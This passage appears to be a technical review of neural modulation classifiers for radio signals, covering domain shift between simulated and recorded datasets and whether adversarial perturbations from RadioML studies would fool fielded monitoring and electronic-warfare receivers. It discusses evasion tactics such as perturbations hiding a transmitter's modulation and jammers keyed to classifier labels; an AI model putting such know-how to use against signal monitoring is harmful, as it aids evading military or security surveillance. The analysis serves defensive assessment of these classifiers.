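In the opposite direction, accuracy rose from about 20% and levelled off above 0 dB, at about 50% for the ResNet and 60% for the convolutional network. Both networks still recognised BPSK, QPSK and 256QAM, and the convolutional network also recognised 8PSK. Neither recognised 16QAM or 64QAM.

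The difference between the two directions probably comes from how much each dataset varies. The blog's signals have random symbol rates and a wider range of pulse shapes and frequency offsets. The 2018 simulation randomizes six quantities for each window, but not the symbol rate. In the RML22 experiments, a network trained at 2 samples per symbol did no better than chance on signals with 8, so a fixed symbol rate could alone cause most of the failure. Snoap and colleagues did not vary the parameters one at a time, so their experiment cannot confirm this.

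The list of class names distributed with the 2018 file is in the wrong order, and using it to match the classes could produce a similar collapse. That is unlikely here, because the networks trained on the blog's signals recognised BPSK and QPSK in the RadioML file, which they would not have done with the wrong list.

### Laboratory radios

The most direct test of RadioML 2018.01A against real transmissions is in *CorteXforge* (Joly, Cardoso and Gorce, October 2026), which presents software that turns a written description of an experiment into transmissions on a French radio testbed. Joly, Cardoso and Gorce used it to record ModForge, a dataset of 2,970,079 windows with the same 24 modulations and window length as RadioML 2018.01A. Four software radios took turns, three transmitting and one receiving, at about 2.45 GHz.

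A convolutional network with 4.9 million parameters, trained only on RadioML, averaged 61.4% accuracy on RadioML test windows and 23.2% on ModForge. Random guessing among 24 classes gives 4.2%. The network assigned many of the modulations to a few labels.

The averages understate the loss on strong signals. Accuracy on RadioML rose with SNR and passed 90%, but accuracy on ModForge did not rise steadily with SNR. Joly and colleagues conclude that noise alone cannot explain the drop, and attribute most of it to the change from simulated to real signals.

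It is less clear which part of that change matters. The testbed is a shielded, partly echo-free room of 180 square metres with almost no outside interference and no moving radios, which are mild conditions for a real radio link. Joly and colleagues do not give ModForge's symbol rates. If they differ from RadioML's, that difference, rather than the hardware or the room, could cause much of the loss, and a simulator with more varied symbol rates could recover it.

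In their 2017 study, O'Shea and colleagues lost much less accuracy when they moved from simulated signals to real ones. They trained ResNets on a million simulated windows each, under several different channel settings, and then tested them on their own recordings of the 24 modulations. The paper gives several figures for this experiment:

- The networks scored 84% to 96% on simulated signals.
- They scored 64% to 80% on the recordings without any further training.
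- Retraining only the last layers on recorded windows recovered about 10 points.
- The best network scored 94% on simulated signals and 87% on the recordings.
- A network trained directly on the recordings scored 95.6%.

The 87% lies outside the range of 64% to 80%, and the paper does not explain why. It is most likely the best network's accuracy after retraining, since adding about 10 points to 80% gives nearly 87%. If so, the loss of "around 7%" in the paper's conclusion is the loss after retraining on labelled recordings, and the best network lost about 14 points without them.

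Even a 14-point loss is far smaller than the loss on ModForge, and the recording conditions explain much of the difference. The radios stood side by side, and their clocks barely drifted apart if the GPS-disciplined ones were in use. The network that did best had trained on simulated signals with small clock errors and no fading, which closely matched the recordings. As far as the paper shows, the same 24 modulators produced both the transmitted and the simulated signals, so their symbol rates and pulse shapes would have matched too. Joly and colleagues, by contrast, generated their signals separately.

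O'Shea and colleagues used 80% of one set of recordings for training and 20% for testing, so both parts came from the same two radios in the same room. The 95.6% accuracy is therefore not evidence of how the classifier performs on other radios.

### Changing the hardware

Radios of different quality can cause a domain shift even when the signals and the room stay the same. De Vrieze, Simić and Mähönen (2018) measured this in *The Importance of Being Earnest* with 250,000 recordings from a small office at 5.75 GHz, comparing laboratory signal generators and analysers with much cheaper USRP B200 software radios. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries. It used twelve computed statistics to tell apart four single-carrier modulations and OFDM, the multi-carrier scheme that WiFi uses.

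The classifier averaged 97.8% accuracy with either kind of equipment when the training and test signals came from the same kind. Accuracy fell to 93.2% and 93.6% when they came from different kinds. The loss of about 4.5 points is small, but it may be larger between signals that don't share a room, a symbol rate and a pulse filter, as these did. The loss also shows that the problem is not limited to neural networks.

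### Fine-tuning on recorded signals

Joly and colleagues fine-tuned their RadioML network by continuing its training on between 0.1% and 100% of the ModForge training windows, and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. The RadioML network matched or beat the other one at every size, and its advantage was clearest with the least data. If the four receivers contributed equally, 0.1% is about 1,900 windows, or 79 per modulation. The simulated data are therefore useful as a starting point, even though a classifier trained only on them does not work on real signals without further training.

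Joly and colleagues tested on recordings from a receiver that had supplied no training windows. However, that radio had transmitted some of the training signals, the radios that sent the test signals were also active in the training recordings, and the room was the same. They acknowledge that the test covers a new receiver but not a new environment.

A high score after fine-tuning can also come from testing under conditions very similar to those in training. Safak, Demirel and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-6 GHz Over-the-Air AMC via Curriculum Fine-Tuned CNN-Transformers*, trained a network on 32 classes at 915 MHz, using two radios that shared a clock through a cable. They then removed the cable, moved to 4 GHz, and fine-tuned the network at five distances between 25 and 75 centimetres. After each round, they tested it at the same distance, and accuracy was between 91.8% and 93.7%.

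The antennas were deliberately misaligned at two of the five distances, and these gave the highest scores. Safak and colleagues point out that this does not show robustness to misalignment, because the network reached those distances last, after the most fine-tuning. They report no accuracy at 4 GHz before fine-tuning, so the size of the domain shift is unknown.

Their list of classes also limits the score, because it includes QPSK and 4QAM as separate classes although both have the same four constellation points. No classifier could tell the two apart from the constellation, even over a perfect link. At 25 centimetres, the network labelled 4,282 of 6,000 QPSK windows as 4QAM. Safak and colleagues attribute this confusion partly to the channel.

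### Signals outside the laboratory

For *Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Radio Frequency Systems*, Clark, Hauser and colleagues (2020) recorded signals outdoors for four months at a Virginia Tech farm, using two software radios in weatherproof enclosures. They still controlled the transmitter, but not the weather or the other users of the spectrum. They collected almost 2.4 million windows per class and trained a hybrid convolutional and recurrent network on tasks with 3, 5 and 10 classes, one of which was noise alone.

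Networks trained on simulated signals classified the simulated test set easily, but on the outdoor recordings their accuracy was generally no better than twice that of guessing, or at most about 40% with five classes and 20% with ten. The simulation included noise, frequency offset and a varying sample rate, the errors a signal detector leaves behind. It did not include the path between the transmitter's converter and the receiver's, which adds echoes and hardware distortion.

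Clark and colleagues also drew the simulated errors from the distributions they had measured outdoors. This changed accuracy on the recordings by at most 8%, and lowered it with ten classes. Realistic ranges for the simulated effects did not make up for the effects the simulation left out.

Recordings worked better but take a long time to collect. By one extrapolation, the ten-class network would need 184.5 million recorded windows per class to reach 95% accuracy, or about three years of continuous recording at the assumed rate. A different curve fitted to the same results gives 56 days for 100%, so neither forecast is dependable.

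A more hopeful result comes from shortwave radio. In *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance*, Scholl (2022) trained networks only on simulated signals and tested them on about 135,000 windows of real ones. The test signals were whatever was on the air, recorded through a public online receiver at the University of Twente from many transmitters and at different times of day and year. The 20 classes included Morse code, AM broadcasts, radio fax and several kinds of radioteletype.

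Scholl made eleven training sets of 120,000 signals each. The first had no impairments, and each later set added or widened one. Five networks trained on each set, and Scholl averaged their results. The steps had very different effects on accuracy with real signals:

- Networks trained on clean signals alone could exceed 40%, where guessing gives 5%.
- Random frequency offsets of up to 250 Hz brought a large gain.
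- Random phase made almost no difference, and sample-rate offsets made little.
- Noise helped, especially when the training set included weak signals.
- Simulating the filter that a receiver applies before classification greatly improved accuracy on weak signals.
- Fading brought a clear gain, but three different fading models gave nearly the same result.

The best training sets reached 95% on strong signals.

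This is good evidence that training on simulated signals can work for signals that nobody arranged for the test. It does not show that the 24 modulations of RadioML would transfer equally well. Scholl's classes are complete transmission standards, which a network can tell apart by their known symbol rates and frequency shifts, and none is a dense constellation such as 64QAM. All the test signals also came from one receiver.

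*Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition* (2025) reports similar success with a network trained on synthetic signals to turn each signal into a short list of numbers, so that similar signals receive similar lists. These lists grouped real signals from practical wireless protocols well, and classification accuracy was competitive with other methods.

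### Why some simulated training sets transfer

The table lists the experiments without fine-tuning. Their accuracies are not strictly comparable, because some are averages over all SNRs and others apply only to strong signals.

| Training signals | Test signals | Classes | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadioML 2018.01A | CSP Blog simulation | 6 | 16.7% | about 20% |
| CSP Blog simulation | RadioML 2018.01A | 6 | 16.7% | about 50% to 60% above 0 dB |
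| RadioML 2018.01A | ModForge recordings | 24 | 4.2% | 23.2% |
| Simulations by O'Shea and colleagues | Their own recordings | 24 | 4.2% | 64% to 80% |
| Simulation of detector errors only | Outdoor recordings | 10 | 10% | mostly below 20% |
| Scholl, no impairments | Real shortwave signals | 20 | 5% | above 40% at best |
| Scholl, all impairments | Real shortwave signals | 20 | 5% | up to 95% |

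Transfer succeeded where the training signals covered the test conditions, and failed where they left out something important, such as the symbol rate or the transmission path. Scholl's experiment supports this most strongly, because it changed the training impairments while keeping the network and test signals the same. The move from simulation to real radio does not by itself explain the failures, since one of the worst results is between two simulators and the best is on uncontrolled radio signals.

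De Vrieze and colleagues found the same pattern when they both trained and tested on real recordings. Their classifier averaged 97.9% accuracy when trained at SNRs from 0 to 20 dB, but 63.1% over the same range when trained only at 10 dB. They then added a second transmitter on the same frequency as the signal. A classifier trained without this interference averaged about 70%, and only about 40% when the signal was 5 dB stronger than the interferer. Training with interference raised the average to at least 95.9%. An ordinary transmission with about a third of the signal's power, not designed as an attack, can therefore greatly reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained without interference.

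Networks need training examples of mild conditions as well as harsh ones. O'Shea and colleagues found that networks trained on stronger impairments did significantly worse on their clean recordings. Training with Scholl's strongest fading models did not cause this problem, probably because each training signal could also be left unfaded.

### Datasets with more varied signals

*Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* introduced Sig53 in 2022 as a simulated successor to RadioML that applies this principle. It has 53 classes and 5.3 million impaired training windows of 4,096 samples. Most impairments occur at random in only some windows. For example, half the windows have fading, and 70% have a frequency shift of up to 16% of the sample rate. The pulse filter's roll-off varies between 0.15 and 0.60.

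The three sizes of EfficientNet that scored about the same on the 2018 file also differ more on Sig53, where accuracy rose from 62.75% for the smallest to 67.46% for the largest. A transformer reached 70.22%, and 71.16% when new signals were generated throughout training so that no window was repeated. All these results are on simulated signals, so they show that Sig53 is harder but not that the networks work better on real signals.

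Even this dataset covers only about 1.5 to 3 samples per symbol. Its signals have roughly 2, and half of them are then resampled by a factor of 0.75 to 1.5. Signals with 8 samples per symbol, as in RadioML 2016.10a, fall outside that range. A receiver could solve this by estimating each signal's bandwidth and resampling it before classification, but errors in the estimate would add another source of domain shift.

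TorchSig, the software behind Sig53, has since added hardware effects. Oh and colleagues describe separate lists of effects for the transmitter and the receiver in version 2.0, because the effects occur in a different order in each. The software applies transmitter effects to each signal alone and receiver effects to the sum of all signals and noise. It applies most effects only some of the time. For instance, three-quarters of signals pass through a nonlinear transmit amplifier. Oh and colleagues intend these effects to help models recognise real signals, but do not measure whether the effects help.

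Other datasets are meant for testing transfer directly. Snoap's *Synthetic Digitally Modulated Signal Datasets for Automatic Modulation Classification* provides two sets from the CSP Blog, CSPB.ML.2018 and CSPB.ML.2022. Both contain 14,000 signals for each of the same eight modulations, but their generation parameters deliberately differ so that researchers can train on one and test on the other. Wang and colleagues published the RML2025 series, simulated sets with steadily worse channel impairments.

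Wang and colleagues use their series to test unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a network on labelled signals from one domain and unlabelled signals from another. Their network takes the I/Q samples, the amplitude and phase, and the autocorrelation, which is the average product of each sample and the complex conjugate of an earlier one. A fixed carrier phase cancels in this product, and white noise contributes on average only at zero delay, so the autocorrelation is more stable across domains than raw samples. But it carries the same information as the power spectrum, which is a poor input on its own, so it can only supplement the other two inputs.

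### Attacks combined with domain shift

Nearly all the attack studies on RadioML test a network on the dataset it was trained on. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025) instead trains classifiers on RadioML 2016.10a and tests them on attacked signals from 2018.01A, using seven modulations that the two datasets share. Random guessing among the seven would give 14.3% accuracy.

The perturbations come from substitute networks. The study combines eleven network designs with five attack methods, trains against 50 of the 55 combinations, and tests with the other five. It compares ordinary adversarial training with meta-learning, which trains starting weights so that a few more training steps can adapt them to any one of the attacks. Some classifiers then adapt to the new dataset using ten labelled windows per modulation, and those in the last column of the table also use unlabelled windows.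 A second network is trained to identify which dataset a signal came from, while the classifier learns internal features that make this difficult. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack, calculated from the study's error rates.

| Training on 2016.10a | No adaptation | Ten labelled windows per modulation | Labelled and unlabelled windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 20.5 | 22.9 |
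| Clean signals | 20.4 | 36.2 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial training | 34.0 | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| Adversarial meta-learning | 46.4 | 54.8 | 60.9 |

Meta-learning clearly helps in this test, but the study does not report accuracy on the new dataset without an attack, so the loss cannot be divided between the attack and the domain shift. The shift alone could account for most of the loss, because the clean-trained network's 20.4% is close to the 20% that Snoap and colleagues measured between two simulators with no attack. The gain from adversarial training may likewise come partly from more varied training signals rather than from resistance to attacks. Both datasets are simulated RadioML releases, and the shift to real signals could be larger.

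This experiment also favors the attacker, because the substitute networks used to generate the test perturbations were trained on 2018.01A, which the classifier had not yet seen. A real attacker might know the local signals better or worse than the defender does.

Domain shift also limits robust accuracy, which cannot exceed clean accuracy. The RadioML network of Joly and colleagues would therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 23.2% on ModForge, whatever its robust accuracy on RadioML. Fine-tuning would raise that limit, but it would also change the weights, so attack results for the original network would no longer apply to the one in use. To separate the effect of domain shift from that of the attack, one would have to measure each network's accuracy with and without an attack of the same relative power, both on its training dataset and on real recordings.

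## Whether the results apply to fielded receivers

In the attack experiments described so far, the classifier received a window that already held one signal, roughly centred and at a sample rate the researchers had chosen. A monitoring or electronic-warfare receiver has to produce such a window itself from a band that may hold dozens of signals. The CSP Blog post *Modulation Recognition Using Cyclic Cumulants, Part II* treats conventional modulation classification as the least general of four versions of the problem. In the most general version, the receiver has to detect, characterise and classify every signal in a scene, whatever its duration, bandwidth, strength or type.

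### From antenna to operator

The German manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz sells monitoring receivers and the software that analyses their output. One of its brochures, Rohde & Schwarz's *R&S®CA120 Multichannel Signal Analysis Software*, describes the whole chain:

1. The software computes the spectrum of a band up to 80 MHz wide (30 MHz on shortwave) and looks for signals above a threshold that follows the local noise level. Users can set limits on duration, bandwidth and level, and can list frequency ranges to ignore.
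2. A digital downconverter shifts each detected signal to the centre of its own narrow band and discards the rest.
3. The classifier measures the signal's exact centre frequency and bandwidth.
4. It determines the modulation, together with parameters such as the symbol rate, the frequency shift or the number of OFDM channels.
5. It compares the signal with known transmission systems by frame structure, bit patterns and mode of operation. For some signals it first demodulates the symbols and then looks for a known code in the bits.
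6. The software adds the signal to a list, with a compass bearing if the samples came from a direction finder. Signals that match nothing appear as "unknown", and the software can record them for later analysis.

The classifier in a receiver can report more than the modulation. The specification of a smaller product, Rohde & Schwarz's *R&S®CA100 PC Based Signal Analysis and Signal Processing Software* (2026), lists 18 quantities that its classifier can report, including bandwidth, symbol rate, start time, burst length, signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and a confidence level. The classifier can also identify the transmission system from a list of more than a hundred, which includes shortwave modems, GSM and aircraft transponders.

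The CA100's automatic detector handles bursts of at least 500 milliseconds. At 320,000 samples per second, the rate for the recommended VHF and UHF setting, a 500-millisecond burst gives 160,000 samples, 1,250 times the length of a RadioML 2016.10a window. The specification does not state how many of those samples the classifier uses. The CA120 has a separate detector for frequency-hopping radios, which stay on each frequency only briefly. This detector measures each hop separately and then groups the hops that seem to come from one transmitter, so short observations do occur in practice.

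| | RadioML 2016.10a test | Rohde & Schwarz's monitoring software |
|---|---|---|
| Length of signal | 128 samples (0.64 ms) | bursts of 500 ms or more, or single hops |
| Samples per symbol | 8 | 5 to 1,024 for demodulating 16QAM |
| Possible answers | 11 modulations | modulations, transmission systems or "unknown" |
| Other evidence | none | bandwidth, symbol rate, timing, bit patterns, sometimes direction |

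Operators can also check a label themselves. Rohde & Schwarz's *R&S®CA210 Signal Analysis Software*, a 2023 brochure, describes a program for analysing recordings with spectrograms, constellation diagrams and plots of phase and frequency over time. Wavecom, which makes decoding software, warns users in its manual about known errors of its classifier and recommends common sense, visual inspection and monitoring experience.

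### Neural networks in products and in service

Rohde & Schwarz advertises deep learning for detecting signals in the shortwave band, where neighbouring signals often overlap and fading can lead a conventional detector to count the sidebands of one signal as separate signals. The company also advertises AI-based recognition in general terms on its product page, *R&S®CA120 Multichannel signal analysis software*, but the specific features listed there are for detection. One of them learns the spectral shape of each signal category from about 30 examples.

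The company's brochures do not explain how the modulation classifier works. Rawlinson (2018), in *Classifying the Unknown*, a student project at Imperial College London, also found no detailed public account of it, but noted that another manufacturer, CRFS, used machine learning to classify the modulation of detected signals. Customers can add their own classifier to the CA120, so some units could be running a neural one with no public record of it.

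The clearest public case of military use of a neural classifier comes from DeepSig, which distributes RadioML. DeepSig's *Real time RF data classification and identification at PCC5* reports that the company's OmniSIG software gave electronic-warfare operators real-time classification during Project Convergence Capstone 5, a US Army event for trying out new technology. DeepSig states that OmniSIG's neural network recognises hundreds of signal types, gives a confidence level and captures samples of unknown signals. This is a supplier's account of an exercise, and it gives no accuracy figures.

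In July 2026, DeepSig released OmniSIG 4.0, which uses a transformer as its default detection model (DeepSig, 2026). Daigle (2025) reported that DeepSig was offering its products for integration into electronic-warfare and signals-intelligence systems. DroneShield has announced an engine that detects both known and uncatalogued drone transmissions, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*.

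Government sources give less technical detail. Pollachek (2024), in *New dismounted spectrum warfare system rapidly addresses critical Army need*, describes a backpack system that the US Army began issuing in the summer of 2024 and plans to give to every brigade combat team. Soldiers use it to survey the spectrum, collect signals, find the direction they come from and carry out electronic attack. Pollachek does not explain how the system identifies a signal or whether it contains a neural network. Nesaw (2025), in *Transformation in Contact units test Spectrum Situational Awareness System*, reports that a newer system was still in trials a year later, when soldiers from three divisions and Special Operations Command used it for three weeks.

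Neither Rohde & Schwarz's brochures nor DeepSig's descriptions of OmniSIG report any tests against adversarial perturbations. The makers or their military customers may have run such tests without reporting them there.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that attacks on RadioML networks threaten receivers in service depends on five premises:

1. The receiver classifies modulation with a neural network that takes short windows of raw I/Q samples.
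2. That network has weaknesses like those of networks trained on RadioML.
3. The perturbation reaches the network intact.
4. A perturbation of the same relative power does similar damage in the field.
5. A wrong label changes what the system or its operator does.

If any assumption behind the published figures is false for a receiver, those figures do not apply to it, although a different attack might still work.

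### The classifier and its input

The first premise is probably half true for OmniSIG. Its classifier is neural but does not seem to work on short raw windows. According to DeepSig's *Spectrum awareness*, the software processes signals in both time and frequency and classifies dozens of signal types at once across wide bands. A recording of that kind includes a signal's bandwidth, its start and end, and its neighbouring signals, none of which appear in a RadioML window. The public documents are not enough to tell whether the premise holds for Rohde & Schwarz's classifier.

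Outside a benchmark, signals differ in bandwidth and so produce different numbers of samples in the same time. Rawlinson rejected raw windows for this reason, since an ordinary network needs an input of fixed size. The range in the CA100 specification includes 1,024 samples per symbol. At that rate, a window of 128 samples covers an eighth of one symbol, from which no classifier could identify 16QAM. A receiver therefore has to resample each signal first or compute features that do not depend on the sample rate.

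*Blind Signal Characterization*, by Rajagopal, Mathuria and Bharadia, describes a project with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. An energy detector cuts each signal out of the spectrum in a box of its own size, so the signals have different sample rates and are often off-centre and much narrower than their boxes. The system centres and resamples each signal, computes a spectrogram and five maps of its cyclostationary features (statistics that repeat at the symbol rate), and passes all six to a transformer.

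The transformer only has to tell single-carrier, multi-carrier and spread-spectrum signals apart, a much coarser task than naming the modulation. It was about 85% accurate on signals the researchers transmitted in their laboratory, using settings unlike those in the training data. An attacker with the weights could still compute a gradient through these steps, because they are mostly Fourier transforms and multiplications. But the perturbation would have to alter the signal's repeating statistics, and attacks on raw samples do not show how much power that takes.

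There is also some evidence that fielded receivers use deep modulation classifiers. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that modulation classification was arguably one of the most mature uses of machine learning in radio and had reached real products. A network that classifies short windows of raw samples is an attractive design for receivers that must react within a fraction of a millisecond, because they cannot wait for a long recording. A manufacturer would have little reason to announce that it used one.

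### Weaknesses shared with RadioML networks

Flowers and colleagues concluded that all radio systems based on machine learning have similar vulnerabilities if the attacker has white-box knowledge. They tested only one network design on simulated signals, so this conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. It is still plausible, because every kind of neural classifier in the RadioML studies lost accuracy under a white-box attack, and there is no obvious reason a commercial product's network would be an exception.

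An attacker would find white-box knowledge of a fielded receiver the hardest requirement to meet. Without it, an outsider would have to compute perturbations on a substitute network and hope that they transfer, and researchers have mostly tested transfer between networks trained on the same data. The training data for DeepSig's OmniSIG are not public, and DeepSig advises against using RadioML with the product, which suggests that a network trained on RadioML would be a poor substitute.

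A fielded classifier can also change after an attacker has obtained its weights. Epiq Solutions (2024), a maker of radio hardware, describes operators labeling new signals in the field with DeepSig's software and loading an updated model onto the sensor, typically in less than a day. This may give only partial protection, because an update that starts from the old weights probably keeps most of what the network had learned, including its weaknesses.

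Retraining a classifier in the field also exposes it to attacks that the RadioML experiments do not measure. Flowers and colleagues distinguish evasion, which misleads a trained classifier, from causative attacks, which corrupt the training. Operators who capture unfamiliar signals and train on them may be using data from transmitters that an adversary controls.

Rohde & Schwarz and DeepSig also use neural networks to detect signals, and an attack on this stage could make the receiver miss a signal altogether, which would be worse for the operator than a wrong label. RadioML has no detection stage, so robust accuracy on it doesn't measure this risk.

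### The perturbation on its way to the receiver

Whether a perturbation arrives intact depends on where it enters. Flowers and colleagues separate three cases:

- With direct access, the attacker changes the numbers at the classifier's input, as Sadeghi and Larsson did in 2018.
- For self-protection, a transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper.
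- For cover, a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, which meets the signal only at the eavesdropper's antenna.

They tested the first two. The self-protection experiment ran entirely in software. They generated 1,000 examples each of BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM signals from random bits, at 8 samples per symbol. They cut the signals into windows of the network's input size, used the network's weights to compute a one-step perturbation for each window, and joined the perturbations into a continuous waveform. They added this to the signal and passed the sum through simulated noise and frequency offset. The classifier labelled the result, while a simulated partner demodulated it and counted the bit errors.

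An eavesdropper does not know where the attacker's windows begin. An energy detector may notice the start of a transmission late, and a classifier may analyse overlapping windows or skip some to keep up. Flowers and colleagues therefore moved the start of the classifier's window by 0 to 127 samples, with 100 trials at each SNR, 10 and 20 dB. A shift of half a symbol weakened the attack but did not cancel it.

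For the frequency test they used a network trained on offsets of up to 1% of the sample rate, so that the offset alone would not confuse it. They varied the offset from −2.5% to 2.5% in steps of 0.1%. Even the smallest offset, which is 320 Hz at 320,000 samples per second, weakened the attack at both SNRs. The laboratory radios of O'Shea and colleagues could be 1.8 kHz apart, so an attacker should expect a mismatch larger than 320 Hz unless the receiver corrects it. Receivers like the CA120 estimate the exact centre frequency before they classify, which would restore some of the attack's strength.

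The perturbation also degrades the attacker's own message. The table gives Flowers and colleagues' results for a transmitter that protects itself. The extra power is the amount the transmitter needs to match the bit-error rate of a clean signal at an SNR of 10 dB.

| Modulation | Perturbation relative to signal | Effect on the eavesdropper | Cost to the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −8 dB | still right 20% of the time at an SNR of 10 dB | about 2 dB more power |
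| BPSK | −4 dB | accuracy near 0% | about 4 dB more power |
| QPSK | not stated | accuracy below 20% | about 4 dB more power |
| 8PSK | −8 dB or stronger | accuracy can fall below 20% | bit errors even without noise, so the link needs error correction |
| 16QAM | −4 dB | weaker than at lower power | 16% of bits wrong without noise |
| 16QAM | 0 dB | weaker than at lower power | 25% of bits wrong without noise |

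The simulations probably underestimate how much the perturbations degrade reception, because the simulated partner was perfectly synchronised with the transmitter. A real partner has to find the timing and carrier phase from the perturbed signal. At the same bit-error rate, the classifier was less accurate on a plain 16QAM signal in noise than on one with the strongest perturbations, so the transmitter would do better to reduce its power. Flowers and colleagues suggest lower power or a directional antenna when the eavesdropper already receives a weak signal.

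Extra power has another drawback outside the simulation. The first stage of a monitoring receiver detects energy, and in free space a transmitter that raises its power by 4 dB can be detected from about 60% farther away. It may hide its modulation from a classifier but become easier to detect and locate, which would leave many military transmitters worse off.

The receiver's filters can also weaken an attack. If a perturbation spread its power evenly over the sampled band of a 2016.10a window, a downconverter set to the signal's own bandwidth would remove about 83% of that power before classification. Flowers and colleagues mention filtering, distortion in the transmitter's power amplifier, and the limited precision of the receiver's analog-to-digital converter as obstacles, but their simulation includes none of them. An attacker who knew the filter could keep the perturbation inside the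 signal's band, but this would do more damage to the message.

Tests with real radios are therefore more informative than simulations. In 2019 Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller still considered it unclear whether adversarial perturbations keep their effect over the air. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, from 2022, gave some evidence that they do. Its perturbations did not depend on the signal's exact samples or timing, and they remained effective between software-defined radios. They also worked when transmitted by a device other than the communicating one, the cover case that Flowers and colleagues had left open. This makes the third premise credible for attacks designed for radio transmission, but not for attacks that need sample-exact alignment. The target was also a research classifier, not a receiver in service.

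### Power ratios in the field

The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) carries over well in one case, when the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal. Both then travel the same path and lose the same share of their power, so the ratio is the same at the eavesdropper as at the transmitter. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) does not carry over, because it depends on the eavesdropper's distance and equipment. The transmitter's operator usually knows neither, and so cannot rely on the noise to hide the perturbation.

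When a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, neither ratio is fixed. In free space, the perturbation loses 6 dB each time the distance to the eavesdropper doubles. To fool the eavesdropper without disturbing the intended recipient, it also has to arrive much stronger at the eavesdropper than at the recipient.

Published PNRs for 2016.10a are also calculated from incorrect noise labels, so many are about 10 dB too low at the most commonly used label. This makes the perturbations seem weaker than they are.

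A longer observation window can help or hinder the attacker. For the weighted-sum classifier described earlier, a computed perturbation has an advantage over random noise of 24 dB with 128 samples and 33 dB with 1,024, because the attacker can change more input values at once. The experiment with three window lengths by Flowers and colleagues also suggests that longer windows help the attacker. The advantage assumes that the perturbation stays aligned over the whole window, which becomes harder as the window grows because a frequency error keeps rotating the constellation. The attacker does not get this gain against a receiver that classifies many short windows and takes a vote. Flowers and colleagues recommend a similar defence, in which the receiver classifies several views of the signal with different time and frequency offsets.

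The range of SNRs also differs between RadioML and the field. Half of the SNR labels in 2016.10a are below 0 dB. The CA100's detector has a setting that reports signals with a measured SNR below 6 dB, and a "robust" setting that raises the threshold by about 2 dB so that mainly signals strong enough to classify get through. Very weak signals would therefore seldom reach the classifier, so average accuracy over all RadioML labels is a poor guide to performance in the field. Results at high SNR, where the attacks by Flowers and colleagues were most effective, are more relevant.

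### The consequences of a wrong label

In automatic processing, a signal's label can determine what the system does with it. An earlier version of the CA120 brochure, Rohde & Schwarz's *R&S®CA120 Multichannel Signal Analysis Software*, describes short user-written scripts that respond to each classification by alerting the user, recording the signal, starting a demodulator or skipping the signal. In the brochure's example, the system records five seconds of audio from any analogue signal and decodes PACTOR III, a shortwave data system, until the transmission ends. If a perturbation caused a PACTOR III signal to be classified as a type the script skips, the system would not decode it.

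Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller describe a case with faster consequences, in which a jammer transmits only when it recognises its target. Many data packets start with a short BPSK section, and corrupting this section destroys the whole packet. The jammer can therefore target only BPSK signals, which makes it hard to detect. A transmitter that disguised its BPSK as QPSK would escape the jamming. The jammer acts on the classifier's label alone, because no operator could intervene in time.

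Elsewhere a wrong label has less influence. A perturbation that makes the classifier output "unknown" may attract attention, because scripts can react to that output and Rohde & Schwarz says analysts should spend their time on the short list of unknowns. To escape notice, an attacker needs a particular wrong label that the operator finds uninteresting, which is usually harder to obtain than just any wrong label.

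The wrong labels may also be close to the right one. When Flowers and colleagues increased the perturbation on single signals, the classifier labeled a BPSK signal as other single-carrier modulations with more constellation points, and it ended up labeling a 16QAM signal as 64QAM. An analyst who received these labels would still know that the signal was single-carrier and digital, and would have its bandwidth, timing and perhaps direction, which the perturbation need not change.

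A receiver can also check a signal's bit patterns. An attacker who wants the intended recipient to read the message has to leave the symbols decodable, and with them the frame structure and synchronisation sequences. A receiver that tries a few demodulators could recognise a known transmission system from these even if its first classification of the modulation was wrong. The attacker can only defeat this check by using a link that the receiver has no record of.

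A receiver with enough data can also look for signs of an attack, for instance with the peak-to-average power test of Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller. With 50 windows the test easily detected attacks on BPSK but not on 16QAM, where a difference of that size would arise by chance 24% of the time. With 200 windows that probability fell to 1.4%. Two hundred windows of 1,024 samples last 0.64 seconds at 320,000 samples per second, which is short enough for a monitoring station but too long for a reactive jammer. The experiment used simulated data and a one-step attack that did not try to evade the test, so a better attacker would be harder to detect.

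The fifth premise is therefore strongest for fast automatic systems and weakest where analysts work on recordings. Manufacturers are moving towards automation. Rohde & Schwarz promotes the CA120's ability to monitor a wide frequency range independently, and DeepSig cites shorter response times at the Army exercise.

### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The strong conclusion, that an attacker can fool receivers in service with the perturbation powers in the RadioML papers, requires all five premises to be true. If each were 80% likely and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be only about a third, and 80% is probably too high for most known products. Their classifiers' inputs are either undocumented or apparently different from RadioML's, and the published powers are unreliable even for the benchmark.

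Neural modulation classifiers have repeatedly failed under small computed perturbations, so anyone who depends on one should find out how it behaves under them. This weaker conclusion holds whether or not the network takes raw samples, and it does not rely on the published power levels.

The owner of a receiver is also well placed to run the test, because they can get the weights or ask the supplier to run it with them. An attack with direct access is the easiest to run and the most favourable to the attacker. If the classifier withstands a well-designed one at a given PSR, weaker attackers at the same PSR will probably fail as well. If it does not, the owner still has to find out whether the attack works after a real transmission and through the detector and filter, and whether it changes the final decision. Wong and colleagues consider captured signals necessary for testing any such system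 before deployment, and the owner can use the same signals for the attack tests.

Many operators buy their classifier as a closed product, so they depend on the supplier to learn whether these results apply to it. A buyer who cannot obtain the weights can at least ask which attacks the supplier has tried, at what power relative to the signal, and whether the attacks accounted for the whole receiver chain.

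### Poor transfer does not make a receiver safe

Networks trained on RadioML do badly on other signals, and one scored only 23.2% on laboratory recordings. This is some reason to think that attacks developed only on RadioML would not carry over to fielded receivers, but it doesn't show that the receivers are safe from an attacker who knows more. Monitoring software is sold commercially, and an adversary who obtains a copy can study its outputs on any number of test signals without knowing the weights.

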